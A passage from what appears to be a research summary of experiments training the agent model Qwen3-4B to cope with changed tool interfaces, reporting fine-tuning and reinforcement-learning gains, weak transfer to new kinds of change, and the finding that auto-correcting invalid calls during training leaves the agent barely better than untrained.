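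Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on a mixture of seven kinds of change and then tested on other kinds. The table shows how much its success rate rose or fell.

| Interface in the test | Change, points |
|---|---|
| Changes used in training | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of one of them | +11.2 |
| New combinations of them | +8.8 |
| New ways of organising groups of tools | +1.2 |
| Other new kinds of change | −2.4 |

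Reinforcement learning on a similar mixture worked better on the trained changes. Success with fully merged tools rose from 36% to 79%, and no other interface got worse. However, when the researchers applied the same changes to four existing benchmarks, the agent gained an average of 3 points with the kinds of change it had trained on and 0.3 points with the others. Varied training seems to teach an agent to handle the particular variations it trained on much more than to read new interfaces in general.

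Liu and colleagues didn't test a consistency penalty, and CIPR would be harder to apply to some of their interface changes. CIPR requires each action in one interface to be matched with an action in the other, but an interface that does everything in one call has no action that corresponds to opening a transaction.

They also found that it matters how the training environment treats invalid calls. They used reinforcement learning to train one agent on transactions, then tested it on an interface where it had to look up the available methods before calling one. Its success rate was 49% when the training environment had rejected invalid calls, even without an explanation, but below 10% when the environment had worked out what each invalid call meant and executed it. The latter was close to the untrained model's 7%. Correcting invalid calls automatically can reduce the effect of an agent's mistakes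 in use, but doing so in training can remove the incentive to learn the interface.
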